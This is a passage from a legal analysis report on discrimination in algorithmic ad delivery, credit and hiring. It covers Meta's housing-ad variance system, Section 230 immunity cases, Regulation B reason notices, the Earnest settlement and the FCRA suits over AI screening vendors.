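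Imana and colleagues bought ads for 36 paired experiments. In each, they ran two copies of the same ad and labeled only one as a housing ad so that VRS would apply to it. They used ads for a hair product, golf, universities, insurance and financial services, since leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. They drew the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

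Without VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 experiments. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 experiments, so there was less to correct. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that had VRS. This method is somewhat circular because it assumes that VRS steers ads to the right audience. But with VRS, a hair-product ad and a golf ad reached similar audiences, which would be unlikely if VRS had no effect.

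But the copies with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.02% more for each thousand people reached. In four of the six hair-product experiments, both groups saw the ad less often with VRS than without it. Researchers call this "leveling down", and the settlement permits it because its targets cover only how an ad's impressions are split between groups.

Imana and colleagues also criticize the targets for counting impressions instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times could have a variance of zero. They add that the targets count every ad equally, so Meta could in theory meet them without correcting its largest ads. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of impressions.

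There is no evidence that Meta did this. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, since ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than the wider group with at least 300. But that comparison is of little use for judging the few ads with millions of impressions.

The government alleged discrimination on all seven grounds in the Fair Housing Act, but VRS deals with only sex and race or ethnicity. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that VRS does nothing about disability, for example, or about people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once.

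### Jobs and credit

Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads in the United States in October 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). It had promised no targets for those ads, and the system seems to have had less effect on them. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. When it was labeled a housing ad, about 43% to 44% of its audience was Black, close to the 42% they estimated for the eligible audience. When it was labeled a job or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% it reached with no label. This was a single ad run on three audiences, so it does not establish how VRS treats job ads in general. The result still suggests that the court order made a difference, since Meta said it was using the same system for housing, job and credit ads.

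### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or said what Meta would do afterward. The U.S. Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, lists no reviewer's report after the fifth, which Guidehouse issued in October 2024 and updated that December. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published terms, recorded changes to only two sentences on Meta's page about special ad categories between June 28 and August 1. That suggests advertisers must still label housing ads, but it does not show whether VRS still adjusts them or how strictly.

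If nobody extended the agreement, Meta's court-ordered duty to meet the targets has ended, and so has the government's promise not to sue during the agreement's term. The government permanently gave up its claims up to June 2022, but it could sue over how Meta has delivered ads since then. The department seems unlikely to bring a new suit based on disparate impact, because it now questions whether such liability is constitutional in employment. The agreement never bound private plaintiffs.

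### What happened to the advertisers

An advertiser that chooses a discriminatory audience is responsible for that choice. In July 2019 the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken federal law by using Facebook's settings to keep women, older workers or both from seeing job ads. Such a finding comes before settlement talks or a lawsuit and does not bind a court. But the legal theory is simple, because an employer that sets an upper age limit for its audience screens out older people as iTutorGroup did, but before they can apply.

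An advertiser that asks Meta to show its ad to everyone but gets a skewed audience is in a much better legal position. Meta is probably not its legal agent, because the advertiser cannot direct how the auction treats particular people. A plaintiff could challenge the decision to advertise on the platform as a practice with a disparate impact, especially if the advertiser advertised nowhere else, but no court appears to have held an advertiser liable on that ground.

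Advertisers can also do little to correct the skew. Corpus and Koenecke reduced it for the state agency by splitting the budget into campaigns aimed at men and campaigns aimed at women. The platforms forbid this for housing, job and credit ads because advertisers once used the same controls to exclude people, so only the platform can fix delivery. Imana and colleagues found that splitting the budget between groups reached more people than VRS at a lower cost, so a plaintiff suing a platform could offer that method as the less discriminatory alternative at step three. The platform might answer that this would mean deliberately sorting people by race or sex.

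Private plaintiffs have struggled even against advertisers that allegedly chose the audience themselves. In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management* (2025), a woman sued several Washington-area apartment managers, alleging that they had set their Facebook ads to exclude older people. She sued under District of Columbia law because the Fair Housing Act does not cover age. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that she lacked standing because she had not shown that the practice injured her personally.

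Ad delivery makes such an injury harder to prove. If a landlord's budget covers one in twenty of the people targeted, an older renter who was excluded would probably not have seen the ad anyway. She could strengthen her case by showing that she was then looking for an apartment in that area at that rent, but the platform holds the records of who saw the ad. A fair housing group that bought test ads could prove the pattern more easily, though after *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* it would have to show that the ads interfered with its own services.

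## When an online platform is immune from discrimination claims

Meta settled with the Justice Department before a judge decided whether Section 230 barred the housing suit. Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects online services from many claims over what other people post. It has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking, among others, but none for civil rights law. A platform that wins under Section 230 usually does so before it has to reveal how it chose who saw an ad.

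### The three-part test

Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling about Prodigy, an online service that deleted some offensive messages from its boards. The judge ruled that this made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for a libelous message it had left up. A service that deleted nothing would have been safer. Congress wanted services to be able to moderate without that risk, so it barred anyone from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider."

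Courts usually ask three questions:

1. Does the defendant provide or use an online service?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information?
3. Did someone else supply that information?

Platforms easily satisfy the first part, and most discrimination cases have depended on the third. The statute defines a content provider as any person or entity responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. A landlord and a platform can therefore both be content providers for the same listing, and a platform can be immune for one part of its site but not another. If a platform isn't immune, the plaintiff still has to prove discrimination.

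### Craigslist

The Fair Housing Act bans publishing a housing ad that states a racial preference, and courts have long enforced the ban against newspapers. Some landlords on Craigslist, the classified-ads site, wrote "NO MINORITIES" or "No children". A civil rights group sued the site, and the Seventh Circuit ruled against the group in *Chicago Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Inc. v. Craigslist, Inc.* (2008). The court reasoned that Craigslist could break the ban only as a publisher, and that it had not written the ads.

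The group argued that Congress had not been thinking about housing ads in 1996. The court agreed but thought this didn't matter because Congress had written a general rule. The group also argued that the Fair Housing Act covers anyone who "causes" a discriminatory ad. The court answered that Craigslist caused the ads only in the sense of giving people a place to post them. The result might have been different if Craigslist had, for example, charged less for discriminatory posts.

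The landlords who wrote the posts had no such immunity. The Seventh Circuit noted that the group could use their candid posts to find them, send testers and sue.

### Roommates.com

Less than three weeks later, an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit decided *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). The site matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. To join, users had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and their roommate preferences on the same three points. The majority considered each part of the site separately.

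| Part of the site | Immune? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Required questions | No | The company wrote them |
| Profile pages showing the answers | No | The company made users answer and supplied the choices |
| Search results and email alerts filtered by the answers | No | The company chose the criteria |
| Optional "Additional Comments" box | Yes | Users wrote whatever they liked |

The company was immune for the comments box, even though the crudest statements appeared there. One user asked for white male roommates and another ruled out Black Muslims, but the company had done nothing to prompt those statements except provide a blank space. Under the court's rule, a site helps develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". A search engine does not do that when somebody types "white roommate" into it. The majority added that courts should resolve close cases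 in favor of immunity.

Three judges dissented from the rulings on profiles and filtering. They argued that sorting and searching other people's information is what online services do, and that the majority had let its dislike of housing discrimination decide a question about platform immunity.

The filtered emails resemble ad delivery because the site did not email a gay man about rooms whose owners had ruled out gay men, and a platform may never show a renter an ad.

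When the case went back to the trial court, the judge found that the site had violated the Fair Housing Act and awarded the plaintiffs nearly $500,000 in legal fees. The Ninth Circuit threw out both decisions in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com, LLC* (2012). The Act covers a "dwelling", which the court took to mean an independent home, not a room in a shared one. The court thought a broader reading would raise serious constitutional problems by letting the government regulate whom people live with. It was therefore lawful for users to choose roommates by sex or family status, and for the site to help them.

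The court also said that if the Act had applied to shared homes, the site would clearly have violated it. A site that offered landlords the same menus for separate apartments would have neither defense.

### Facebook's targeting tools

The Ninth Circuit applied the *Roommates.com* rule to Facebook's menus for advertisers in *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023). Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, said that she and a white friend sat side by side and ran the same housing search on Facebook, and that the friend saw more ads. Two of the three judges held that Section 230 did not bar the suit, because Facebook had created the audience categories, decided which users belonged in each and given advertisers a simple way to exclude those users.

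Facebook replied that no advertiser had to exclude anyone, and that it offered the same tools to advertisers of every kind. The majority thought the first point weak. On the second, it noted the allegation that Facebook had promoted the tools to housing advertisers with success stories from a developer, a real estate agency and a mortgage lender. The third judge dissented only on standing, reasoning that Vargas had not shown that any advertiser had excluded her. The decision is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent.

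*Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), a published decision of the California Court of Appeal, also covers ad delivery. Samantha Liapes, who was 48 and had no life insurance, sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate among customers. She alleged that Facebook sent one life insurance ad only to men aged 30 to 49. Advertisers had to set an age range and gender for each ad. The default included all adults, but Facebook's training materials encouraged advertisers to narrow it.

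The Unruh Act generally requires intentional discrimination, so a skewed audience alone would not have been enough. The court found that Liapes had alleged intent, because Facebook's tools expressly used age and gender, and it held that a profit motive was no excuse. It also held that she could sue Facebook for aiding the insurers' discrimination.

In its Section 230 analysis, the court relied on the allegation that the delivery algorithm favored certain ages and genders even when the advertiser had asked to reach everyone. It reasoned that this made Facebook "more akin to a content developer". The ruling only let the case continue.

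Both decisions read *Roommates.com* too broadly. That 2008 opinion said a housing site could let users filter by their own criteria, even discriminatory ones, and stay immune if it did not require such criteria. Facebook did not require them either, since advertisers could leave the default unchanged. The legal scholar Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting*, also accuses the *Liapes* court of ignoring the difference between publishing an ad and selling the product, and of overlooking that insurers routinely price life insurance by age and gender. The pricing point may help an insurer defend its choices, but it has little to do with immunity.

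Ad delivery strengthens the plaintiff's case in one way, because the platform, not the advertiser, chose the skew in who sees the ad. But it is harder to call the platform a "developer" of the ad when it has not changed a word of it. A plaintiff can avoid that problem by arguing that her claim is not about the ad's content.

### The college ads case

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights nonprofit in Washington, made that argument about college ads. Its complaint, filed on February 11, 2025, alleged that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users (Equal Rights Center, 2025). It relied on a 2024 study that found this pattern even when advertisers chose neutral audiences. According to the complaint, students at for-profit colleges graduate less often and owe more. Meta's system for evening out the audiences of housing, job and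 credit ads does not cover education ads.

On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). One of the two local laws behind the claims, the D.C. Human Rights Act, guarantees people full and equal enjoyment of the services of any "place of public accommodation", which includes businesses that have no physical premises or charge nothing. Williams accepted that Facebook and Instagram could be such places, that personalized advertising could be one of their services, and that the complaint alleged unequal service because of race. She called this an "archetypal" claim under the Act.

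The Equal Rights Center could use the second law, the Consumer Protection Procedures Act, to enforce the Human Rights Act because courts in the District treat a merchant's discrimination against consumers as an unfair trade practice. The consumer law also lets public interest organizations sue on behalf of a class of consumers, so the nonprofit avoided the argument over diverted resources that ended the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's case against CoreLogic.

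The nonprofit also brought a deception claim under the consumer law. Meta tells users that it shows them the ads most relevant to them, but the complaint alleges that it chooses the ads partly by users' race. The nonprofit does not have to prove that Meta meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

Williams rejected the Section 230 defense because the nonprofit had no complaint about the ads themselves. In Craigslist's case, a landlord had written an illegal sentence. In Meta's case, the college ads were lawful whoever saw them, and the alleged wrong was Meta's choice of audience. Williams held that the immunity covers only harms that originate in the content, so it does not apply merely because advertisers supplied the ads that Meta allegedly steered.

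This is a clearer account of ad delivery than the one in *Liapes*, but it comes from a single trial judge. Williams took the rule from an earlier ruling by a colleague, and the parties did not ask her to depart from it. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025), who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, reads the order as upholding both intentional-discrimination and disparate-impact theories. Williams accepted that the complaint alleged a racial reason, but she discussed only disparate impact in detail.

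Meta's answer was due on August 14, 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* as ongoing, and no later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Is recommending the same as publishing?

Appeals courts disagree about algorithms that choose what each person sees, mostly in cases about violence and harm to children.

The Third Circuit's *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. About eight weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had said that platforms engage in their own expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, and that Section 230 protects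 a platform only from claims over other people's speech.

Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* objects that deciding to host a post is also protected expression, so the court's reasoning would end the immunity altogether. The Third Circuit did suggest that TikTok might have been immune if the girl had found the video by searching for it.

The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's algorithm had fed the gunman extremist material. The court held that choosing what to show each user is part of publishing and upheld the dismissal of her claims. Walker's *Algorithmic Armor* (2026) criticizes the ruling for ending the case before she could obtain documents about how the recommendations worked. People suing over ad delivery face the same problem,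 since only the platform knows whether its software uses race.

In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a case about scam ads on Facebook, the Ninth Circuit barred users' non-contract claims but let them sue over promises Meta had allegedly made to them. The court asked where the duty behind a claim came from and whether obeying it would force Meta to monitor what other people post. Under that test, a discrimination plaintiff has a good argument, because the duty not to sort customers by race also applies to businesses that publish nothing, and Meta's adjustments to housing ads change bids and don't require anyone to judge what the ads say.

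In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state's suit over Instagram's allegedly addictive design to go ahead. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the court traced the alleged harm to the platform's design rather than its content. Williams's reasoning about college ads is similar.

Some judges on the Ninth Circuit also want to narrow the immunity. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* reports that judges in an April 2026 case, *Doe v. Meta Platforms*, drew the same conclusion from *Moody* as the Third Circuit had. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) say that Judge Berzon's and Judge Nelson's frameworks differ but both depart from existing law. They think the conflict between the circuits may force the Supreme Court to take up the question, which it avoided in *Gonzalez v.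 Google* (2023).

*Anderson* may help discrimination plaintiffs less than it seems. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A platform could argue that its ad auction is that kind of system because it predicts clicks and expresses no view. The approach in the college ads case avoids this dispute because a complaint about unequal service does not depend on whether ad delivery is speech. That approach also makes *M.P.* easier to distinguish, since the harm there depended on what the posts said.

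Platforms now have a harder time getting an early ruling from the Ninth Circuit. On August 10, 2026, the court dismissed Meta's appeal in the litigation over harm to young users because it did not yet have jurisdiction. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an advocacy group that had filed a brief against Meta, companies must wait until the trial court has finished before they can appeal rulings that deny them Section 230 protection. By then the plaintiffs will usually have seen the companies' documents.

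### Words and decisions that an AI agent produces

None of the discrimination cases above involved text that an AI model wrote. The closest rule, from *Roommates.com*, is that a site is not immune for content that "it creates itself".

Much of the early comment suggested that Section 230 does not protect content created by AI. During the argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry or polemics would go beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and would not be protected, though he said this while asking a question, not in a ruling. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House, said in 2023 that it does not protect a company whose AI created the content. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that year to deny the immunity in claims involving generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt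 to pass it without a full vote, and that Congress ended without enacting it.

Scholars have been more divided on whether companies are immune for what their chatbots write. Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that a chatbot's output is the company's own because the program composes it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), thought immunity could depend on design, since a system that quotes other people's pages has a better claim to it than one that writes its own sentences. The lawyer Jess Miers argued for immunity on the ground that users' prompts drive the output.

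Whether the vendor of a leasing assistant is immune depends largely on who supplied the discriminatory content. If a landlord types "we do not accept families with children" and the software only displays it, the vendor can compare its software to the comments box in *Roommates.com*. If the vendor offered that sentence as a ready-made option, the software looks more like the menus the company wrote in that case. If the model produced the statement without the landlord's instruction, the vendor will struggle to name anyone else as its source. The AI agent cannot be the statute's "another information content provider," because a content provider has to be a person or entity.

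A model developer could make a similar argument about ads. Suppose a landlord asks a general-purpose model to tidy up an ad that says "no kids", and the model only corrects the spelling. The landlord wrote the illegal part, and *Roommates.com* protects edits unrelated to it. But if the landlord asked only for a lively description and the model added "perfect for couples without children", the model introduced the preference. A listing site that carried either ad would probably be immune, as Craigslist was.

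Section 230 is harder to apply to decisions than to words. If an AI agent rejects a woman's rental application, her complaint is that she did not get the apartment, so her claim does not treat the landlord or the vendor as a publisher. A screening company might still argue that it only passes on records from courts and credit bureaus. The Fourth Circuit rejected a similar defense in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), in which a company allegedly replaced details in criminal records with its own misleading summaries and sold the results to employers. The court held that the company could be responsible for inaccuracies it had introduced itself. An applicant's score, such as 443, is even further from the original records, because it did not come from a court or credit bureau.

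## Liability of lenders, lead generators and credit-report companies

Rejected borrowers can sometimes avoid the disputes over causation and legal agency that tenants and job applicants have faced, because two federal laws impose duties on companies based on their role. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers creditors, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers consumer reporting agencies, which compile information about people for lenders, landlords, employers and others. Several of these duties apply even if nobody discriminated.

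### Who is a creditor

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act defines a creditor mainly as someone who extends or arranges credit, while Regulation B defines one as someone who "regularly participates in a credit decision, including setting the terms of the credit". Its rules against discriminating and against discouraging applicants also apply to anyone who regularly refers people to creditors or chooses creditors for them.

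The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it. According to *Comment for 1002.2*, a company that might buy a loan is a creditor if it influences the lender by indicating whether it will buy. Real estate brokers, car dealers and home builders who only pass on applications are creditors for limited purposes.

A vendor whose model automatically approves and prices loans fits the regulation's wording fairly well, since setting terms is the regulation's own example of participation. A loan buyer is comparable because it too only influences someone else's decision. But the commentary says each lender must validate its scoring system on its own data, even if it built the system from other lenders' data, which suggests that the lender, not the supplier, is responsible for the system. The statute is a bigger obstacle to treating the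 vendor as a creditor, because a company that licenses a model to a bank does not extend or arrange credit in any ordinary sense, and courts no longer have to accept an agency's broader reading. No court appears to have held that a seller of underwriting software is a creditor.

A company whose AI agent connects borrowers with lenders is more exposed to liability. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), a customer alleged that a car dealer had checked her credit report and sent her application to no lender. The Seventh Circuit held that the dealer could be a creditor with the full set of duties, because it had effectively denied her credit. An AI agent that runs a loan marketplace and drops weak applications does much the same thing. If the agent forwards every application and only suggests lenders, its operator probably owes only the two limited duties.

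Regulation B protects a creditor that had no reasonable notice of another creditor's violation, but this defense may not help a marketplace, which can see lenders' decisions even if nobody complains. If one lender refused nearly every older applicant for months, a plaintiff could argue that the marketplace had reasonable notice before it sent that lender another older applicant. The defense does not cover the marketplace's own sorting.

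### Lead generators and people who never apply

A lead generator collects the details of people who want a loan and sells them to lenders. It can discriminate before anyone applies, for example by showing cheap loans mainly to white users and expensive ones mainly to Black users. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't clearly cover this conduct because it protects an "applicant". In *CFPB v. Townstone Financial* (2024), the Seventh Circuit held that the Act also allows a ban on discouraging people who have not yet applied.

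The CFPB has since narrowed that ban. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the ban has covered only statements and images since July 21, 2026. The creditor must also know, or have reason to know, that the statement or image would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. The ban therefore doesn't cover choosing not to show someone an offer. The Fair Housing Act may still help if the loan is for a home, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the new rule.

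The CFPB also challenged steering on a ground unrelated to discrimination. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) advised that a comparison site or lead generator can commit an abusive practice by steering people toward whichever lender pays it more. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that a borrower trusts to find the best loan. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the statute it interpreted still bans abusive practices.

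### Why "the model decided" is not a reason

A creditor that refuses an application must tell the applicant within 30 days and either give the main reasons or explain how to get them. This duty protects every applicant, but it does not bind those who refer applicants to creditors.

A conversation can trigger a lender's duty to send a notice. Under the CFPB's commentary, an enquiry becomes an application if the lender evaluates the person's information, decides to decline and tells them so, whatever the person asked. A chatbot that asks about someone's bankruptcy and replies that the lender would not approve a mortgage has therefore refused an application, while one that explains the lender's limits on debt has only given information. A lender that lets an AI agent discuss eligibility freely could refuse applications without realizing that it owes anyone a notice.

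Regulation B specifically bars a lender from explaining a refusal by saying that the refusal followed its internal standards or that the applicant's score was too low. Telling the applicant "the model declined you" is no better. The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.

CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes an acceptable way to find the main reasons for a denial. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 90.

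| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 32 | 34 | 2 |
| Debt compared with income | 14 | 26 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Default rate among borrowers from her college | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| **Total** | **64** | **90** | **26** |

The lender should name her debts and her college's default rate as its reasons. It must name the default rate even if she cannot see how other students' defaults relate to her, but it does not have to explain why either factor counted against her. Disclosing the credit report it used, or the key factors behind her credit score, does not replace giving these reasons.

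The method suits a scorecard that adds up points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there may be no separate points to compare. Lenders often use a second program to estimate how much each input mattered. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that such estimates only approximate the model and that the lender must be able to check their accuracy. It concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defense.

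The bureau's next circular on the subject, issued in September 2023, dealt with the bureau's sample forms, on which lenders tick common reasons for refusing credit. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) concluded that lenders using AI may rely on this checklist only if the listed reasons are the real ones. For example, if an algorithm refuses people because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" will probably not be enough.

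The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty remains, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, and the 2026 amendments did not change the notice rule. Lawyers can still cite the circulars' reasoning, and NCLC (2025) has published advice on using withdrawn guidance in court. But borrowers no longer have a federal regulator publicly committed to the circulars' reading of the law, which matters most when a lender relies on an approximate explanation and says it is good enough.

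Lenders have one defense that landlords lack under *Meyer v. Holley*. If an application reaches several lenders through a third party and that party sends the refusal notice, a lender is not liable for the third party's mistake if the lender supplied accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent errors. A bank could use this defense if a marketplace's AI agent misstated the reasons for refusal, but not if the bank's own model produced the wrong reasons.

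### Earnest

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about discrimination and the reasons it gave for refusing loans. Earnest denied breaking the law. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations.

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average default rate among borrowers from each college. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also objected to a rule, in place until June 2023, under which Earnest automatically refused anyone without at least a green card before considering whether they could repay.

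The allegation about the default rate was stronger than the one about the green-card rule. The CFPB's commentary allows lenders to consider immigration status, though not to refuse people because they come from a particular country, and the state alleged only that the rule created a risk of unequal outcomes by national origin.

Some of the allegations about notices concerned basic failures. Employees chose the reasons for manual refusals from a drop-down menu that at times left out education factors the models scored. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached the result.

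The refinancing model was a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen, so that part of the case offers little guidance on bias that a model learns by itself. The state also alleged, more relevantly, that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to copy its underwriters' earlier decisions. Those underwriters had wide discretion to override the refinancing model and could, for instance, offer better terms to someone at a leading law firm.

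The state accepted the agreement instead of suing. It alleged violations of its consumer protection law, which bans unfair practices, and treated breaches of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as unfair. It also alleged that failing to test the models for disparate impact was unfair in itself. An attorney general can sue over missing tests alone, which a private borrower would find hard to do. That claim does not depend on Regulation B, which no longer recognizes disparate impact.

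Under the agreement, Earnest must:

- set up an algorithmic oversight team, with a named chair, to which employees can report suspected bias without repercussions
- test its models and automatic-refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint
- keep an inventory of each model's training data, settings, dates of use and test results, and keep records of decisions for four years
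- use interpretable models, and be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every refusal notice
- stop using the Cohort Default Rate, college rankings and the green-card rule
- report to the attorney general after an initial review, and then annually for three years

Earnest was a lender using its own models, so the settlement does not help determine when a vendor is liable. Like the SafeRent agreement, it sets no precedent. Its rules on interpretable models and accurate reasons are similar to the position in the CFPB's 2022 circular, which the agency had withdrawn two months before the settlement.

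### Duties without discrimination

*Data Broker Space*, a set of slides by lawyers Chris Friedman, Leslie Sowers and Michael Silver (2024), summarizes the core of the Fair Credit Reporting Act's definition of a consumer reporting agency. The term covers anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates consumer information in order to supply consumer reports to third parties, for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative. A consumer report can cover someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics as well as their debts, if the recipient uses it to decide on credit, insurance, a job or a tenancy.

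Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, show people their files on request and investigate what they dispute, usually within 30 days. A lender, landlord or employer that refuses someone because of a report must name the agency that supplied it. Employers must also get the applicant's written permission before obtaining a report, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. If a company breaks the Act willfully, each victim can recover $100 to $1,000 without proving a financial loss, which makes class actions attractive.

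Plaintiffs do not have to show that a report treated any group worse, but the Act's accuracy rule gives them a remedy only if the report was inaccurate. Mikhail Arroyo's shoplifting charge was a genuine record, so the rule gave him no remedy for the refusal.

The case against TransUnion shows how the duties apply to an ordinary screening business. In October 2023, the Federal Trade Commission and the CFPB sued the credit bureau and its rental-screening subsidiary. They alleged that the company's reports listed the same eviction case more than once, misstated how cases had ended and included sealed records. They also alleged that it did not tell renters which vendors had supplied their criminal and eviction records. A renter who doesn't know where an error came from may correct it at one screening company and then find it in another company's report. TransUnion agreed to pay $11 million in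 compensation to renters and a $4 million penalty.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

TransUnion was plainly a consumer reporting agency, but a company that sells AI software to employers may not be. On January 20, 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI in California state court. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* in the case also relies on a California law on investigative reports and on the state's unfair competition law.

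The plaintiffs suing Eightfold allege that it collects data from social media and other online sources and sells employers tools that rank candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Its customers include Microsoft and Chevron. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* describes the alleged product as a score from 0 to 5 for an applicant's likelihood of success, and Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "introvert". The plaintiffs say Eightfold never told them about the reports or gave them a way to correct errors.

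Neither claims discrimination. Chang suggests that their lawyers, who include a former chair of the EEOC, avoided the legal-agent theory in *Mobley* because Eightfold recommends candidates to recruiters but does not reject anyone itself. A court might therefore not treat it as the employer's legal agent. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, it does not matter who makes the hiring decision.

The case is now in federal court in Northern California. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it only makes software, which employers use internally to analyze information that applicants provided. No court appears to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

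Eightfold can draw on a strong precedent, *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). Software from the mortgage company Fannie Mae had wrongly reported to lenders that a couple had a past foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing Eightfold's case, held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because the lenders did the evaluating and Fannie Mae only gave them a tool.

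But the court also relied on Fannie Mae's purpose, which was to buy mortgages rather than sell reports, whereas Eightfold sells evaluations. The result may depend on where Eightfold's data comes from. If its software only reads the résumé that a candidate sent to the employer, it looks like Fannie Mae's tool. If Eightfold adds information it gathered elsewhere, as the plaintiffs allege, it looks more like a credit bureau. Similarly, the vendor of an AI leasing agent would face far less legal risk if the agent read only an applicant's own documents than if it searched the web for her and reported back to the landlord.

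The CFPB supported the plaintiffs' approach in a 2024 circular on algorithmic hiring scores, but withdrew the circular along with the others. Even if the plaintiffs win, applicants might not see everything, because the Act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from the files that agencies must disclose. Applicants would have a better chance of getting the score from the employer, which would have to give them a copy of the report before rejecting them. That copy could also help people who suspect discrimination. The plaintiffs in *Mobley*, for example, have struggled to learn what Workday's software reported about them.

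### SCHUFA

American law assumes that a credit-report company does not make the lending decision. When a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the notice must state that the credit-report company did not make the decision and cannot explain it, according to a Federal Reserve summary. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* in December 2023.

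A German lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and said its customers made the decisions.

The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the scorer could avoid the rule by calling its work preparatory, while the lender that owed the explanation would lack the information to give one. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

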